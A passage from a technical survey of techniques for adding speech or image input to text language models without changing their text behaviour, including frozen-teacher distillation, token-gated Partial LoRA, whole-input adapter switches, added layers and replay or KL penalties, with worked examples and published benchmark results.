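Cuervo and colleagues also use the original backbone as a frozen teacher. This reduced drift, but their forgetting score still rose slightly during training, even when distillation was the only loss. Part of the reduction probably comes from their data. They alternate stretches of 5 to 15 spoken words with stretches of 10 to 30 written ones, and apply the loss to the written words. Many of the predictions therefore follow ordinary text, so the loss constrains the model's behaviour on something close to typed input. For their final models, they also drew a third of the first-stage batches from a text corpus, so distillation alone can't account for those models' good text scores.

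Cao, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *X-OPD*, provide evidence that a model's text answers can get better or worse even when its teacher is frozen. They trained the whole backbone of Qwen3-Omni, with its text-only counterpart as the teacher. Before training, Qwen3-Omni scored 5.5% lower than the teacher on typed questions. Training on spoken questions alone, with the student writing its own answers and the teacher scoring each token, reduced this gap to 2.5%. A more standard distillation loss, with the same teacher and data, widened it to 15.8%.

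The standard loss also did worse on speech, so this isn't a case where the speech answers match perfectly while the text answers drift unnoticed. The two runs computed their losses differently, so the cause is uncertain. One plausible reason is that a student training on its own answers already gives those tokens a high probability, so the updates change the model less.

Cui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Modality Gap from the Input Side*, reduce the problem before distillation begins. Their encoder transcribes the recording, and the backbone receives the transcript as ordinary text tokens, preceded by a single vector that summarises how the speaker sounded. They train the backbone on the original text model's responses to the same transcripts. In the worked example, the speech logit would start close to 2, leaving little for g to correct. Because the training input is almost identical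 to typed text, any drift in the typed answer would also show up in the loss.

*CORD* (2026), from a team at Baidu and two universities, uses a live teacher. It compares a model's predictions after a recording with the same model's predictions after the transcript, using the current weights for both. The predictions already agreed on most tokens before training. On one test, four-fifths of tokens had a divergence below about 0.23, and the large disagreements fell on words such as "Therefore" and on the letters of answer options. *CORD* gives tokens with large disagreements extra weight in training. It also adds a reward when a judge model finds that the spoken and typed questions led to the same answer, even if that answer is wrong.

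The method didn't make the models collapse. On school mathematics, Qwen2-Audio's accuracy on spoken questions rose from 20.7% to 36.2%, compared with 40.5% on typed questions. The typed score is a sound reference because it was measured before training, so a later loss of text ability can't make the gap between speech and text look smaller. But this comparison measures only the improvement in speech, so a developer would need to test typed questions again after training to find any drift in the text answers.

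A live teacher is attractive because it needs no second model in memory. With LoRA, a frozen teacher doesn't need one either, because the developer can switch the adapter off to compute the teacher's answer and on to compute the student's. *Reducing the Output-Mode Gap in Speech Language Models via Joint-Output On-Policy Distillation* (2026) likewise takes both its teacher and its reference model from a single frozen copy of the base model. Full fine-tuning overwrites the original weights, so a frozen teacher requires either a separate copy of them or a stored set of the teacher's predictions.

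## Adapters applied only to speech or image tokens

An ordinary LoRA update changes text answers because it acts on every token, but it doesn't have to. The system itself inserts the speech vectors into the input, so it has a record of which positions hold speech and can apply the update only there:

y = Wx + m(x)BAx

Here m(x) is 1 at speech or image positions and 0 everywhere else. An adapter that follows this rule is called token-gated. The gate depends on where a vector came from, not on its values. In the earlier two-number example, the update learned from speech also moved the text token to (0.6, 1.1). With the gate, the text token stays at (0.6, 0.8), even though it still overlaps with the speech token.

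The gate also changes which positions train the adapter. An ordinary adapter trains on the typed prompt and the written answer as well as on the speech. With the gate, the gradient for BA is the sum of m(x) g xᵀ over all positions, and m(x) is zero at text positions, so only speech positions contribute. The loss is still computed on the words of the answer, but its gradient reaches the adapter only through the speech positions that those words attend to.

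### Partial LoRA

The method was first used on images, in *InternLM-XComposer2* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which called it Partial LoRA. The paper argued that existing models either treated image and text tokens alike, ignoring their differences, or treated them as entirely separate, which made them hard to align. With Partial LoRA, both kinds of token share the backbone's weights and only the image tokens get a correction. Dong and colleagues used rank 256 in every linear layer of InternLM2, a 7-billion-parameter text model.

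Their finished model doesn't preserve text behaviour exactly, because they froze the backbone only in the first stage of training. In the second, they trained the backbone, the image encoder and Partial LoRA together. To limit the change in text behaviour, they cut the backbone's learning rate to a fifth and drew 10% of the data from InternLM2's own text fine-tuning set. They then compared the model's writing with that of GPT-4 and two larger open models, but not with InternLM2's, so the comparison can't show how much the text answers changed.

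In BLSP-KD, Wang, Liao and colleagues used Partial LoRA for speech. They reasoned that speech varies with speaker, accent and background noise in ways that text doesn't, and that a connector may be too small to handle all that variation. They also wanted to avoid the degenerate solution described earlier, which the gate rules out.

### What the gate guarantees

The guarantee takes only a few steps to prove. Suppose that A and B are the only trained weights inside the backbone, and that each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. Take any text token with no speech before it, and compare the adapted model with the original:

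1. Before the first layer, the token's vector comes from the frozen embedding table, so it is the same in both models. The same goes for every earlier token.
2. In the first layer, m is 0 at all these positions, so their queries, keys and values are the same in both models. Attention at this token uses nothing else, so its result is the same too. The rest of the layer handles each position separately, again with the original weights.
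3. The second layer therefore receives the same vectors as in the original model, and the argument repeats up to the last layer, where equal vectors give equal logits.

In a text-only input, every position meets the condition, so the model computes exactly the original probabilities for the first token of its answer. That token is also text, so the same holds for each later token. The proof doesn't depend on the values of A and B, so the guarantee holds regardless of the length of training or the content of the data.

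In a mixed input, the guarantee covers all the text before the first speech token. That text usually includes the system prompt, so a server could compute the prompt's keys and values once and use them for both the original and the adapted model. In some designs, tokens can also attend to later ones, and the guarantee then holds only when the whole input is text.

An implementation can slightly weaken the guarantee if it computes BAx at every position and multiplies it by zero for text. Adding the result normally changes nothing, but if BAx has overflowed to infinity, multiplying it by zero gives an invalid number (NaN) that corrupts the output. In *Modality-Gated Deep Adapters*, Tonmoy, Hoque and colleagues (2026) switch adapters on or off for a whole input. They avoid such problems by skipping the adapter's arithmetic when the gate is closed, and they check that the outputs then match the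 original model's to the last bit. A token-gated model can do the same for text-only input.

### What can change after a recording

Text tokens that follow a recording go through the original weights, but they attend to speech tokens whose keys and values the adapter has changed. Suppose a text token's query scores 2 against a speech token and 0 against an earlier text token, which gives attention weights of 0.88 and 0.12. If the adapter adds (0, 0.5) to the speech token's value, the text token's attention output shifts by 0.88 × (0, 0.5) = (0, 0.44). If the adapter instead changes the speech token's key so that its score falls from 2 to 0, both weights become 0.5 and the speech token contributes less to the output. In either case, the text token enters the next layer with a different vector.

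The model predicts its answer from text positions, where the adapter is off, so the adapter can influence the answer only when those positions attend to the speech tokens. Softmax attention weights are never exactly zero, so the representation of every later text token can change at least slightly.

When a user plays a recording and then types a question, the recording is still part of the input and the question's tokens attend to it. The model's answer, including whether it refuses a harmful request, may therefore differ from the original model's. The gate guarantees the original response only if the whole conversation is text, so a developer would have to test typed requests both with and without an earlier recording.

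The gate also limits what the adapter can learn. The adapter can change the information that answer tokens receive from the speech, but not the weights applied at the answer tokens, which turn that information into words. In *ParaBridge*, an ordinary adapter made its largest changes in the last two of 48 layers, where the model forms its output. A gated adapter can do much less there. In the last layer, it can affect the answer only through the keys and values at speech positions, because no later layer uses the speech tokens' vectors. The gate may therefore make it harder to learn a task that requires a new style of answer, not just a better understanding of the recording.

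### Why the update cannot be merged

A developer can merge an ordinary LoRA update into W, but merging a gated one would apply it to every token, including those the gate is meant to exclude.

No other single matrix can replace the gated layer in general, because it would have to give the same output as W for every text token and the same output as W + BA for every speech token. In the two-number example, one matrix could do this for a single text token, (0.6, 0.8), and a single speech token. But if (0, 1) is also a text token, the two text tokens span the whole plane, and only W gives the same output as W for both. Merging is therefore possible only if the text tokens don't span the whole input space.

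The gated model therefore has to find the speech or image positions in every input and treat them separately. Luo and colleagues measured the extra arithmetic in Image-LoRA, their gated method for images. For a 7-billion-parameter model and an input with about 4,200 image tokens, the adapter needed 5.3 billion operations. By the usual estimate of two operations per weight per token, the backbone needs about 70,000 billion for the same input, so the adapter adds less than 0.01%. Once the model starts writing its answer, every new token is text and the adapter adds no more operations.

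Running many requests at once is harder because their image tokens differ in number and position, so the hardware can't process the whole batch in the same way. Luo and colleagues write that the method would need substantial low-level optimisation to reach competitive speed.

Some speech developers prefer an update they can merge into the model. *AuRA* (Cheng, Shi and colleagues, 2026) removes the speech encoder and uses rank-256 LoRA to train the first four layers of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to encode speech instead. The system marks the audio tokens, but uses the marks only during training, to select the vectors that should match a speech recogniser's. The LoRA acts on every token, so typed questions also go through the changed layers.

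### How well it works for speech

Wang, Liao and colleagues added Partial LoRA as the last of three steps. They first trained only the connector, then the speech encoder as well, and finally Partial LoRA in the backbone. They tested translation from English on two collections of recordings, CoVoST and MUST-C, using BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation. For question answering they used Self-BLEU, in which the reference is the original text model's own answer to the correct transcript. Higher is better throughout:

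| What they trained | CoVoST (BLEU) | MUST-C (BLEU) | Questions (Self-BLEU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connector | 22.0 | 20.3 | 45.8 |
| Connector and speech encoder | 22.5 | 20.0 | 47.1 |
| Connector, speech encoder and Partial LoRA | 22.7 | 20.5 | 46.3 |
| Nothing: Whisper transcribes for the text model | 24.3 | 23.3 | 50.3 |

Partial LoRA raised translation scores by 0.2 and 0.5 points and lowered the question-answering score by 0.8. The changes are small, and the paper gives no error bars. Each step also continued training from the one before, so part of any gain may come from the extra training and not from the adapter. The pipeline with Whisper still scored higher on all three tests, although Whisper was trained on 680,000 hours of audio and the speech model's own training used about 3,000.

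Self-BLEU is also a strict measure. When the text model answered Whisper's transcripts, which had a word error rate of only 2.8% on a standard test, its answers scored 50.3 against its answers to the correct transcripts. One different word early in an answer can change the rest, so a fall of 0.8 doesn't necessarily mean that the answers got worse. Wang, Liao and colleagues chose the measure because they found ChatGPT unreliable as a judge of answer quality.

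The experiment doesn't show whether the gate was necessary, because it didn't include a model trained with ordinary LoRA or a test on typed questions. The gated model would have matched the original on typed questions by construction, so the informative test would have been to try the ordinary LoRA model on them.

A later speech paper, *Is Text All You Need?* (2026), includes a similar test of a different design. Its model also starts from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and adapts the attention matrices. After speech training, the model scored 12.01 points lower than the original on typed instructions (IFEval) but 2.26 points higher on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning. The embedding table stayed fixed, so both changes came from the adapted matrices. Applying the same updates only at speech positions would have eliminated both changes, but it might also have made the model worse at speech. Neither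 paper tests that trade-off, and the best evidence on it comes from work on images.

### Image-LoRA

Luo and colleagues compared ordinary LoRA with Image-LoRA, which is narrower than Partial LoRA because it changes only the value matrices, and only in some attention heads. A head is one of several attention calculations that a layer runs in parallel, each with its own queries, keys and values.

To choose the heads, they attach a rank-1 update to each one at the image positions and run the model forwards and backwards once on each training example. A head's score is the squared size of the loss gradient for the update's matrix B. For a small training step, the expected fall in the loss is proportional to this score. They then pick high-scoring heads that differ from one another. In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL model, they kept 28 of 112 heads.

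They chose values because changing them is the most direct way to alter the information that text tokens get from an image. Within one layer, a text token's result depends on its own query and on the keys and values of the tokens it attends to. Changing an image token's query therefore has no effect on the text token in that layer. Changing the image token's key affects how much attention it gets, and changing its value affects what information the text token takes from it.

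The main test was ScreenSpot-Pro, in which the model sees a screenshot and an instruction and has to give the coordinates of the right place to click. Luo and colleagues varied the number of image tokens by resizing the screenshots, while the text stayed at about 850 tokens. The table gives the percentage of correct clicks for the largest and smallest screenshots:

| What the adapter changes | 4,195 image tokens | 1,677 image tokens |
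|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original model) | 22.38 | 9.12 |
| **Image tokens only, 28 heads** | | |
| Keys | 29.60 | 13.77 |
| Keys and values | 34.77 | 15.49 |
| Values (Image-LoRA) | 37.35 | 18.24 |
| Queries and values | 34.08 | 17.73 |
| Queries, keys, values and outputs | 34.42 | 20.48 |
| **All tokens, all heads** | | |
| Queries and values (ordinary LoRA) | 37.18 | 20.48 |
| Queries, keys, values and outputs | 34.77 | 21.51 |

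Image-LoRA and ordinary LoRA perform about equally well with the largest screenshots, scoring 37.35% and 37.18%, a difference of one click on the 581-example test. With the smallest screenshots, Image-LoRA gets 13 fewer clicks right. A 72-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern, with Image-LoRA scoring 58.35% against ordinary LoRA's 58.18% for the largest screenshots and 36.49% against 40.45% for the smallest.

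Luo and colleagues link the shortfall to the smaller share of image tokens, but the table suggests that the restriction to values also contributes. The gated adapter matched ordinary LoRA on the smallest screenshots, at 20.48%, when it changed all four attention matrices. That version needed about 11 times as many trainable weights as Image-LoRA. The token gate may therefore reduce accuracy only slightly, although single runs on 581 examples are too little evidence to be sure.

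A second test also suggests that the gate does not always fail when text outnumbers image tokens. On RefCOCO, where the model locates an object from a description, Image-LoRA scored 93.0% and ordinary LoRA scored 93.2% on inputs with only 426 image tokens. This is encouraging for speech, since a short spoken question may fill only a few dozen positions. But the original model already scored 83.0% on RefCOCO, so the adapters had less to learn than on ScreenSpot-Pro.

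To check text behaviour, Luo and colleagues gave the models trained on ScreenSpot-Pro the 1,319 written mathematics problems in GSM8K. The original model and Image-LoRA both scored 25.55%, and ordinary LoRA scored 24.79%. The proof already implies that the first two scores should be equal, so the match confirms that the gate worked as intended. Ordinary LoRA's loss amounts to about 10 problems, which could be chance. A small loss is also unsurprising after training on only 1,000 examples at rank 8. This result is weak evidence about longer training, which has caused much larger losses in other models.

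The gate may help when a model could otherwise learn to ignore the new input. Each question in the ViLP test comes with one picture that shows the answer its wording suggests and two that show something else. Luo and colleagues trained on the first kind of picture and tested on the others. Image-LoRA did 7.67% better than ordinary LoRA, plausibly because an ordinary adapter can learn to answer from the question's wording, while a gated one can act only on the picture. Speech models might benefit similarly when a typed prompt hints at the answer, but this experiment did not test speech.

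The method needs the new input to have its own token positions. Some models, such as Llama-3.2-Vision, have no image tokens in the sequence and instead feed image information directly into the text tokens' vectors. Luo and colleagues point out that a token gate has no clear meaning in such models, and Image-LoRA behaves much like ordinary LoRA.

### Gated models that still change text

The proof requires that no trained weight acts on text tokens. Several models choose which tokens an adapter applies to by type, but break this condition by training other weights that do act on text. *Modality-Specialized Synergizers for Interleaved Vision-Language Generalists* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) freezes the backbone and sends image tokens through one adapter and text tokens through another. It aims to improve stories and instructions that mix words and pictures, not to preserve the model's behaviour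 on text. Typed questions go through the trained text adapter, so the model's answers to them can change.

A less obvious case is the model that Dutt, Hanspal and colleagues taught to produce images. As described earlier, it lost far less text ability with Partial LoRA, an adapter that acted on image tokens alone, than with ordinary LoRA. The backbone was a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer has 16 small sub-networks, or experts, and a router that sends each token to four of them. The researchers applied Partial LoRA at rank 64 in the attention matrices, but they also trained the routers and experts, without a gate to limit those changes to image tokens.

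Text tokens use those routers and experts, so the guarantee doesn't hold. The model also gained new output entries for image tokens, which take probability away from words unless the system blocks them. Scores fell on all nine text tests, by between 0.05 and 0.25 points, which is consistent with a slight drift. But the baseline scores are those reported for the original model, so a small difference in test settings could also have caused the drop.

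Dutt, Hanspal and colleagues attribute the near-preservation to how tokens were routed to experts. With Partial LoRA, the first layer sent image tokens mainly to experts 1, 2, 4 and 14, which were among the least used for text. With ordinary LoRA, image and text tokens often went to the same five experts, so training on images could overwrite what the model used for text. The separation under Partial LoRA emerged during training without being enforced, and was weaker in the middle layers.

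Partial LoRA matched ordinary LoRA in image quality, scoring 12.57 against 12.58 on a standard measure of how closely generated pictures resemble real ones (lower is better). That result may not hold for spoken questions, because the adapter is active on the output when a model draws a picture but off for every word when it answers a recording in writing.

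## Added parts that are switched off for text

A token gate decides at each position whether an adapter runs. Many models use a simpler rule, the whole-input switch. If the input contains no speech or images, the added parts do not run at all. If it contains any, they run at every position, including the typed instruction and the model's own answer:

y = Wx + mBAx

Here m has a single value for the whole input, 1 if there is any speech and 0 if there is none. In the two-number example, the text token stays at (0.6, 0.8) in a typed conversation but moves to (0.6, 1.1) if the conversation includes a recording.

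For text-only input, the switch preserves the original model as exactly as a token gate does, and the proof is shorter because every operation is the original one. In mixed input it protects much less, because it turns the adapter on for all the text, whereas a token gate preserves how the model processes text before the first recording. If a user adds a recording to a long typed conversation, the switch forces the server to recompute the keys and values it had stored.

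In exchange, the adapter has more capacity. It can act directly on the answer's tokens, which a token-gated adapter can't. It is also easier to run at full speed, since a developer with enough memory can keep two copies of the backbone, one with the update merged in, and send each request to the right copy.

### Transcribing first, then answering

Granite-speech answers a spoken question in two calls to the model, first transcribing the audio and then answering the transcript. Its LoRA turns on when a prompt contains both the audio placeholder token and an audio file, so it is off for the second call. Both calls use the same copy of the backbone, so no second language model is needed in memory.

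Each spoken question takes two generation calls, and the answer can't begin until the transcript is finished. Saon and colleagues suggest reducing this overhead by reusing stored keys and values. But their LoRA changes the value matrices at every position, so even the system prompt has different stored values in the two calls. To give the same output as it would without reuse, the second call can reuse only keys and values that earlier calls stored with the LoRA off.

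The second call receives only words, so the text model can't detect whether the speaker sounded upset. Saon and colleagues list emotion among the information they hope to add.

In their safety test, they paired harmful typed instructions with faint noise while the LoRA was on, and the model repeated each instruction word for word without carrying it out. When they used real speech instead of noise, it repeated the instruction and then transcribed the speech. They conclude that the model keeps its backbone's refusal behaviour, but it repeated the requests without refusing them. More likely, LoRA training on transcription and translation had taught the model to copy out whatever it received. This is harmless in a transcriber, but it is a large change in how the model handles typed instructions. Any refusal has to come from the original model, which reads the text in the second call.

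### A separate adapter for each kind of input

Microsoft's *Phi-4-Mini Technical Report* (2025) describes Phi-4-Multimodal, which answers spoken questions directly. Its backbone is Phi-4-Mini, a text model whose 3.8 billion parameters stay frozen. One LoRA, with rank 320 and 460 million weights, handles speech. Another, with 370 million weights, handles images, including images accompanied by speech. A typed sentence therefore goes through the original backbone if it comes alone, the backbone with the speech LoRA if it comes with speech but no image, and the backbone with the image LoRA if it comes with an image. Because the LoRAs are separate, developers can add another kind of input without changing how the model handles the existing ones.

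Microsoft claims that performance on text-only input is unchanged. This follows from the design if both adapters are off, but the published tests don't confirm it. The tables of language and coding benchmarks include Phi-4-Mini and not Phi-4-Multimodal. The text safety tests do cover both models, and their results differ:

| Text safety test | Phi-4-Mini | Phi-4-Multimodal |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies, English | 3.75% | 4% |
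| Harmful replies to prompts with known jailbreaks | 1.25% | 2.25% |
| Harmful replies, average of eight languages | 3.91% | 5.06% |
| Refusals of harmful requests (XSTest) | 93.5% | 92% |
| Refusals of harmless requests (XSTest) | 20.8% | 26.4% |

Two models that run the same computation should differ only by chance. Chance may explain some of these gaps, because another model played the user in the tests of harmful replies and its prompts could vary between runs. But Phi-4-Multimodal had the higher rate of harmful replies in all eight languages, which would be unusual if chance were the only cause. The report doesn't explain the gaps, but Microsoft may have tested a different version of the backbone, used different settings or left an adapter on. Comparing the two models' logits on a few typed prompts would show whether the computation is the same.

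### New layers in a frozen backbone

Developers can also add whole layers and remove them for text. In *Adapting Text LLMs to Speech via Multimodal Depth Up-Scaling*, Yano, Suzuki and Watanabe (2026) tested this with two sizes of the text model SmolLM2. They inserted 8 new layers among the 32 in the 360-million-parameter model and 6 among the 24 in the 1.7-billion-parameter model. They froze the original weights and trained only the new layers and the embeddings of new speech tokens.

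Each new layer starts as a copy of the layer before it, but with the output matrices of its attention and feed-forward parts set to zero. Leaving out normalisation, the layer computes

H = X + Attention(X)

Y = H + FeedForward(H)

When those matrices are zero, both added terms are zero and Y = X, so the enlarged model initially behaves like the original. The layer can still learn, because the gradient for a matrix depends on its input, which isn't zero.

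Yano and colleagues trained on about 48,000 hours of English speech, with transcription as the only task and no text-only data. For comparison they also trained models with full fine-tuning and with LoRA, choosing LoRA ranks that gave it as many trainable weights as the new layers. The table shows the larger model, with the new layers left on during the text tests. The text score is the average accuracy on eight tests:

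| Method | Word error rate, clear speech (%) | Word error rate, harder speech (%) | Text score (%) | Change in text score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original text model | – | – | 69.0 | – |
| Full fine-tuning | 2.3 | 5.6 | 36.5 | −32.6 |
| LoRA, rank 356 | 3.2 | 7.1 | 33.4 | −35.7 |
| **New layers** | | | | |
| Spread evenly | 2.4 | 5.5 | 60.8 | −8.3 |
| In the bottom and top quarters | 2.5 | 5.7 | 61.0 | −8.0 |
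| In the top half | 2.9 | 6.3 | 66.4 | −2.7 |
| In the middle | 3.0 | 6.4 | 59.4 | −9.6 |
| In the bottom half | 2.9 | 6.3 | 58.5 | −10.5 |

With the new layers spread evenly, the model transcribed about as well as it did with full fine-tuning and lost a quarter as much text ability. When the system removes the new layers, the text score returns to exactly 69.0, because the original weights never changed.

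Random guessing would score about 34% on these tests, since five offer four options and three offer two. Full fine-tuning and LoRA therefore reduced the model to roughly guessing, so the difference between their drops in score means little. With evenly spread layers left on, the model kept about three-quarters of its original margin above guessing.

Yano and colleagues' result for LoRA looks very different from that of Xiang and colleagues, who found that LoRA lost much less text ability than full fine-tuning. But Xiang and colleagues used rank 8, a fifth of Yano and colleagues' learning rate, and varied dialogues instead of transcription alone. Yano and colleagues also describe only one learning-rate schedule. LoRA often needs a higher learning rate than full fine-tuning, so its transcription might improve if its rate were tuned separately.

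The smaller model gave similar results. With evenly spread layers, its word error rates were 3.1% and 6.7%, compared with 2.7% and 6.0% with full fine-tuning. It lost 1.9 points on text, compared with 22.2 with full fine-tuning. With LoRA, it lost 22.0 points on text and had higher word error rates, at 11.3% and 17.3%.

Yano and colleagues describe the effect of position as a trade-off, because spreading the layers out gives them more influence over both speech and text. The trade-off is clearest for layers in the top half, which did the least damage to text but transcribed speech less well than evenly spread layers. Layers in the bottom half were worse than evenly spread ones on both measures. A developer who removes the layers for text-only input can choose the best position for speech, because the text losses then matter only for mixed input.

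They also tried E-Branchformer, a layer designed for speech recognition, which adds a convolution branch that picks up short patterns in sound. In the larger model, it lowered the error rates to 2.3% and 5.3% and the text loss to 6.8 points, while training 60% fewer weights than full fine-tuning. Text tokens skip the convolution branch but still go through the new attention and feed-forward parts, so the text scores still change. If text tokens skipped all of the new layers, the layers would be token-gated and text-only input would need no separate switch.

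Finally, Yano and colleagues gave the larger model a recorded sentence with a written instruction and a few examples. With the new layers on, it translated the sentence into French, simplified it and summarised it, although its speech training had covered only transcription. The fully fine-tuned model repeated the word "in". The published outputs all come from one recorded sentence, so they show that the model with the new layers kept some ability to follow instructions, but not how reliably it did so.

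### Keeping the switch correct during training

Tonmoy and colleagues put a small adapter after each of the 28 layers of a frozen model that turns text, images and video into vectors for search. The adapters have 44.2 million weights in total and run only when the input contains audio. Their output matrices start at zero, like those of the new layers in SmolLM2. Running the adapters only for audio is especially useful for search because a company may have stored millions of vectors from the original model. Those vectors remain valid after the company adds audio, so it doesn't have to recompute them.

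Tonmoy and colleagues rejected LoRA because it would change the vectors for text. Switching LoRA off for text, as Granite-speech does, would avoid that change.

To save memory, many training programs use gradient checkpointing, which discards each layer's intermediate results after the forward pass and computes them again during the backward pass. If the gate closes between the two passes, the second computation leaves out the adapters, and the gradients no longer match the model that produced the loss. Tonmoy and colleagues therefore keep the gate open through both passes and use a form of checkpointing that stops with an error if the two computations differ.

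The opposite mistake is to process text while the gate is open. The adapters would then change the text vectors that serve as training targets, so the program stops if anyone tries. After each run, it also checks that no original weight has changed. The bit-for-bit comparison of outputs described earlier is still needed, because an adapter can change the output without changing the original weights.

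With 45,000 training pairs, the adapters raised the share of recordings whose correct caption was in the top ten results from 63.1% to 66.5%. The gains across three random seeds were 3.4, 4.6 and 5.4 points. The control model had the same connector but no adapters, so the gains are what the adapters added beyond the connector alone.

### Training no weights in the backbone

If developers train only the encoder and connector, the backbone has no added parts to switch off. Any lost ability to answer spoken questions must come from the speech path or from how the backbone handles the vectors that path produces.

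Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Freeze-Omni*, connected speech to the text model Qwen2-7B-Instruct in this way. They first trained an encoder on 110,000 hours of transcribed speech, then trained it further, together with a connector, so that the frozen backbone produced transcripts. To make the model answer questions instead of transcribing them, they trained only a few prompt vectors, which the system inserts before each spoken question. They trained these vectors on 60,000 conversations in which the backbone had written the answers.

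They compared Freeze-Omni's accuracy on spoken questions with its backbone's accuracy on the same questions in writing:

| Test | Freeze-Omni, spoken (%) | Backbone, typed (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web Questions | 44.73 | 45.13 | 0.40 |
| LlaMA Questions | 72.00 | 77.67 | 5.67 |
| TriviaQA | 53.88 | 63.93 | 10.05 |

Only the first test supports their claim that the model performs at the same level on spoken and typed input. Misheard names are a plausible cause of the larger gaps, since the model got 3.8% of words wrong on clear English recordings and 9.8% on harder ones. *Cross-Modal Knowledge Distillation for Speech Large Language Models* found an even larger gap of 24 points for the same model, so the size of the gap depends heavily on the test.

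A frozen backbone can also limit what a model does with speech, as it did in VoiceTextBlender's frozen version. *SpeechLLMs for Large-scale Contextualized Zero-shot Slot Filling* (2025) measures this effect on a task where a model had to extract specified details from call-centre conversations. The task is scored by F1, which combines the share of extracted details that were correct with the share of correct details that the model found. Adding LoRA to the backbone raised F1 from 0.402 to 0.665 with a small convolutional connector, from 0.658 to 0.707 with a linear one, and from 0.697 to 0.768 with a larger feed-forward one.

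With a frozen backbone, the model with a transformer connector scored 0.742, higher than the model with a linear connector and LoRA. Adding LoRA to the transformer-connector model did not significantly improve it. Some of the apparent drop in performance from freezing the backbone is therefore due to a weak connector. The best score in the comparison still came from a model with LoRA.

Recent projects still freeze the backbone. *Language-Aware Distillation for Multilingual Instruction-Following Speech LLMs with ASR-Only Supervision* (2026) freezes the language model to protect its reasoning, and trains a connector between it and a frozen speech encoder. In *FreezeEmpath*, Hong, Zhou and Feng (2026) also give the backbone information about how the speaker sounds. They observe that a text model can already answer kindly if the prompt mentions that the speaker is sad. A small network reduces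 the emotion in a recording to one vector, and the system places that vector after the speech, between a few ordinary words that help the backbone interpret it.

To train this network, Hong and colleagues combine a spoken request with the emotion vector from a different recording. The target is the answer the frozen backbone gives when it receives the request as text with the emotion's name added, so they need no recordings of real empathetic conversations. The method works because the backbone can already respond appropriately to a named emotion. It would help less with a skill the backbone lacks, or with sounds that are hard to describe in words.

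A model described as "frozen" can still behave differently from the original. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM Is All You Need*, describe a frozen model that listens and speaks at the same time. They froze the original weights of Qwen3-Omni but trained rank-16 LoRA on its attention matrices, along with other new parts. The model's behaviour can change whenever the LoRA is on, as the answers to typed questions did in *Is Text All You Need?*.

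### A conversation that starts with speech

Suppose a user asks aloud, "How many legs does a spider have?", gets the answer "Eight", and then types "And a crab?" The typed question makes no sense without the spoken one, so the system has to keep the first turn in some form. The designs process the second turn differently:

| Design | Form in which the spoken question remains | Weights that process "And a crab?" |
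|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | Speech vectors, processed with the adapter | Adapted |
| Token-gated adapter | Speech vectors, processed with the adapter | Original |
| Whole-input switch | Speech vectors, processed with the adapter | Adapted |
| Granite-speech | Transcript | Original |
| Frozen backbone with a connector | Speech vectors, processed by the original backbone | Original |

When a user sends a recording and then types a message, a whole-input switch keeps the adapter on because the recording is still part of the input. The adapted model therefore processes the typed message, as with ordinary LoRA. If the message were a harmful request, any refusal would have to come from the adapted model. With a token gate, the adapter affects the typed words only through their attention to the recording.

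A frozen backbone has no adapter that could affect later text, but the typed words still attend to the connector's vectors. If those vectors represent "spider" poorly, the model may misunderstand the follow-up question. In Granite-speech, the second turn is an ordinary text conversation, which the original model answers as if the user had typed both questions. But if the first call had transcribed "spider" as "cider", the error would stay in the conversation, and the text model would have only the wrong word to work with.

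A developer could also switch an adapter off for the second turn while keeping the keys and values stored from the first. The typed words would then go through the original weights, but they would attend to a system prompt, a recording and an answer that the adapted model had processed. With a token gate, the original model would have processed the system prompt. Removing the new layers from SmolLM2 partway through a conversation would cause the same problem, because the new layers had changed the vectors from which the original layers computed their stored keys and values.

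Replacing the recording with a transcript before the second turn avoids this, as long as the system also discards the stored keys and values and reprocesses the conversation as text. That takes extra computation and removes the speaker's tone, but it gives any model with a whole-input switch the same protection as Granite-speech.

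## Training on text as well, and other ways to soften the update

Token gates and whole-input switches keep the trained weights away from typed text. Many developers instead let text pass through those weights and try to stop its answers from changing much. The most common way is to train on text as well as speech:

total loss = speech loss + λ × text loss

The weight λ sets how much the text loss counts. Developers often set it indirectly, by choosing how much of the training data is text. In *Distilling Text LMs into Speech-to-Speech LMs by Matching Internal Text Predictions*, one batch in five contains only text, which on average has the same effect as λ = 0.25. The text loss acts directly on the model's answers to typed prompts, but only those in the training data.

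### Labelled text or a frozen copy

Replay usually means training on typed prompts with reference answers, using the ordinary next-token loss. The alternative is a KL penalty, which compares the model's predictions on typed text with those of a frozen copy of the original.

Labelled replay and the KL penalty differ even before the model has drifted. Suppose the original model gives "yes" a probability of 0.88, and the reference answer is "yes". Under labelled replay, the gradient for the "yes" logit is 0.88 − 1 = −0.12, so the first step already makes the model more confident. Under the KL penalty, it is 0.88 − 0.88 = 0. If speech training then raises the probability to 0.96, the KL gradient becomes 0.08 and lowers the probability back towards 0.88, while the replay gradient is −0.04 and still raises it.

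Labelled replay therefore teaches the model whatever the text contains. *Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho et al., 2026) shows that the two losses agree on average if the original model wrote the replay text. If that model answers "yes" 88% of the time and "no" 12% of the time, the labels it produces have an average gradient of zero, although each label still pushes the probability of "yes" up or down.

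They tested the difference by training Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to write Verilog, a language for describing circuits. Llama's original training data isn't public, so they replaced it with either text from the open OLMo 3 project or text that the Llama model generated when given only the marker that starts a document. With either replacement, the KL penalty removed almost all the forgetting on three tests of science and general knowledge. Labelled replay of the OLMo text caused more forgetting than no replay. They suggest this happened because the model then had to learn a second unfamiliar kind of text on top of Verilog.

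Substitute text can also help. When Chou, Zhou and Livescu replayed ordinary web pages to their speech model, it retained more facts and continued recordings more fluently. The perplexity of its continuations, which is lower when a separate text model gives the words a higher probability, was 56.9 with distillation alone and 51.0 with web text added. Web pages may have suited the model because its backbone had learned from raw documents and had no chat training.

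*Can Generative Retrievers Learn Semantic IDs Without Forgetting How to Speak?* (2026) applies the KL penalty to a text model that is learning new tokens for retrieval. The model in training writes a reply to a typed prompt, and the penalty compares its probabilities with the frozen copy's at every position of that reply. According to the paper, the penalty constrains the model's probabilities but does not directly train any particular ability.

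### Why the protection stops at the sampled text

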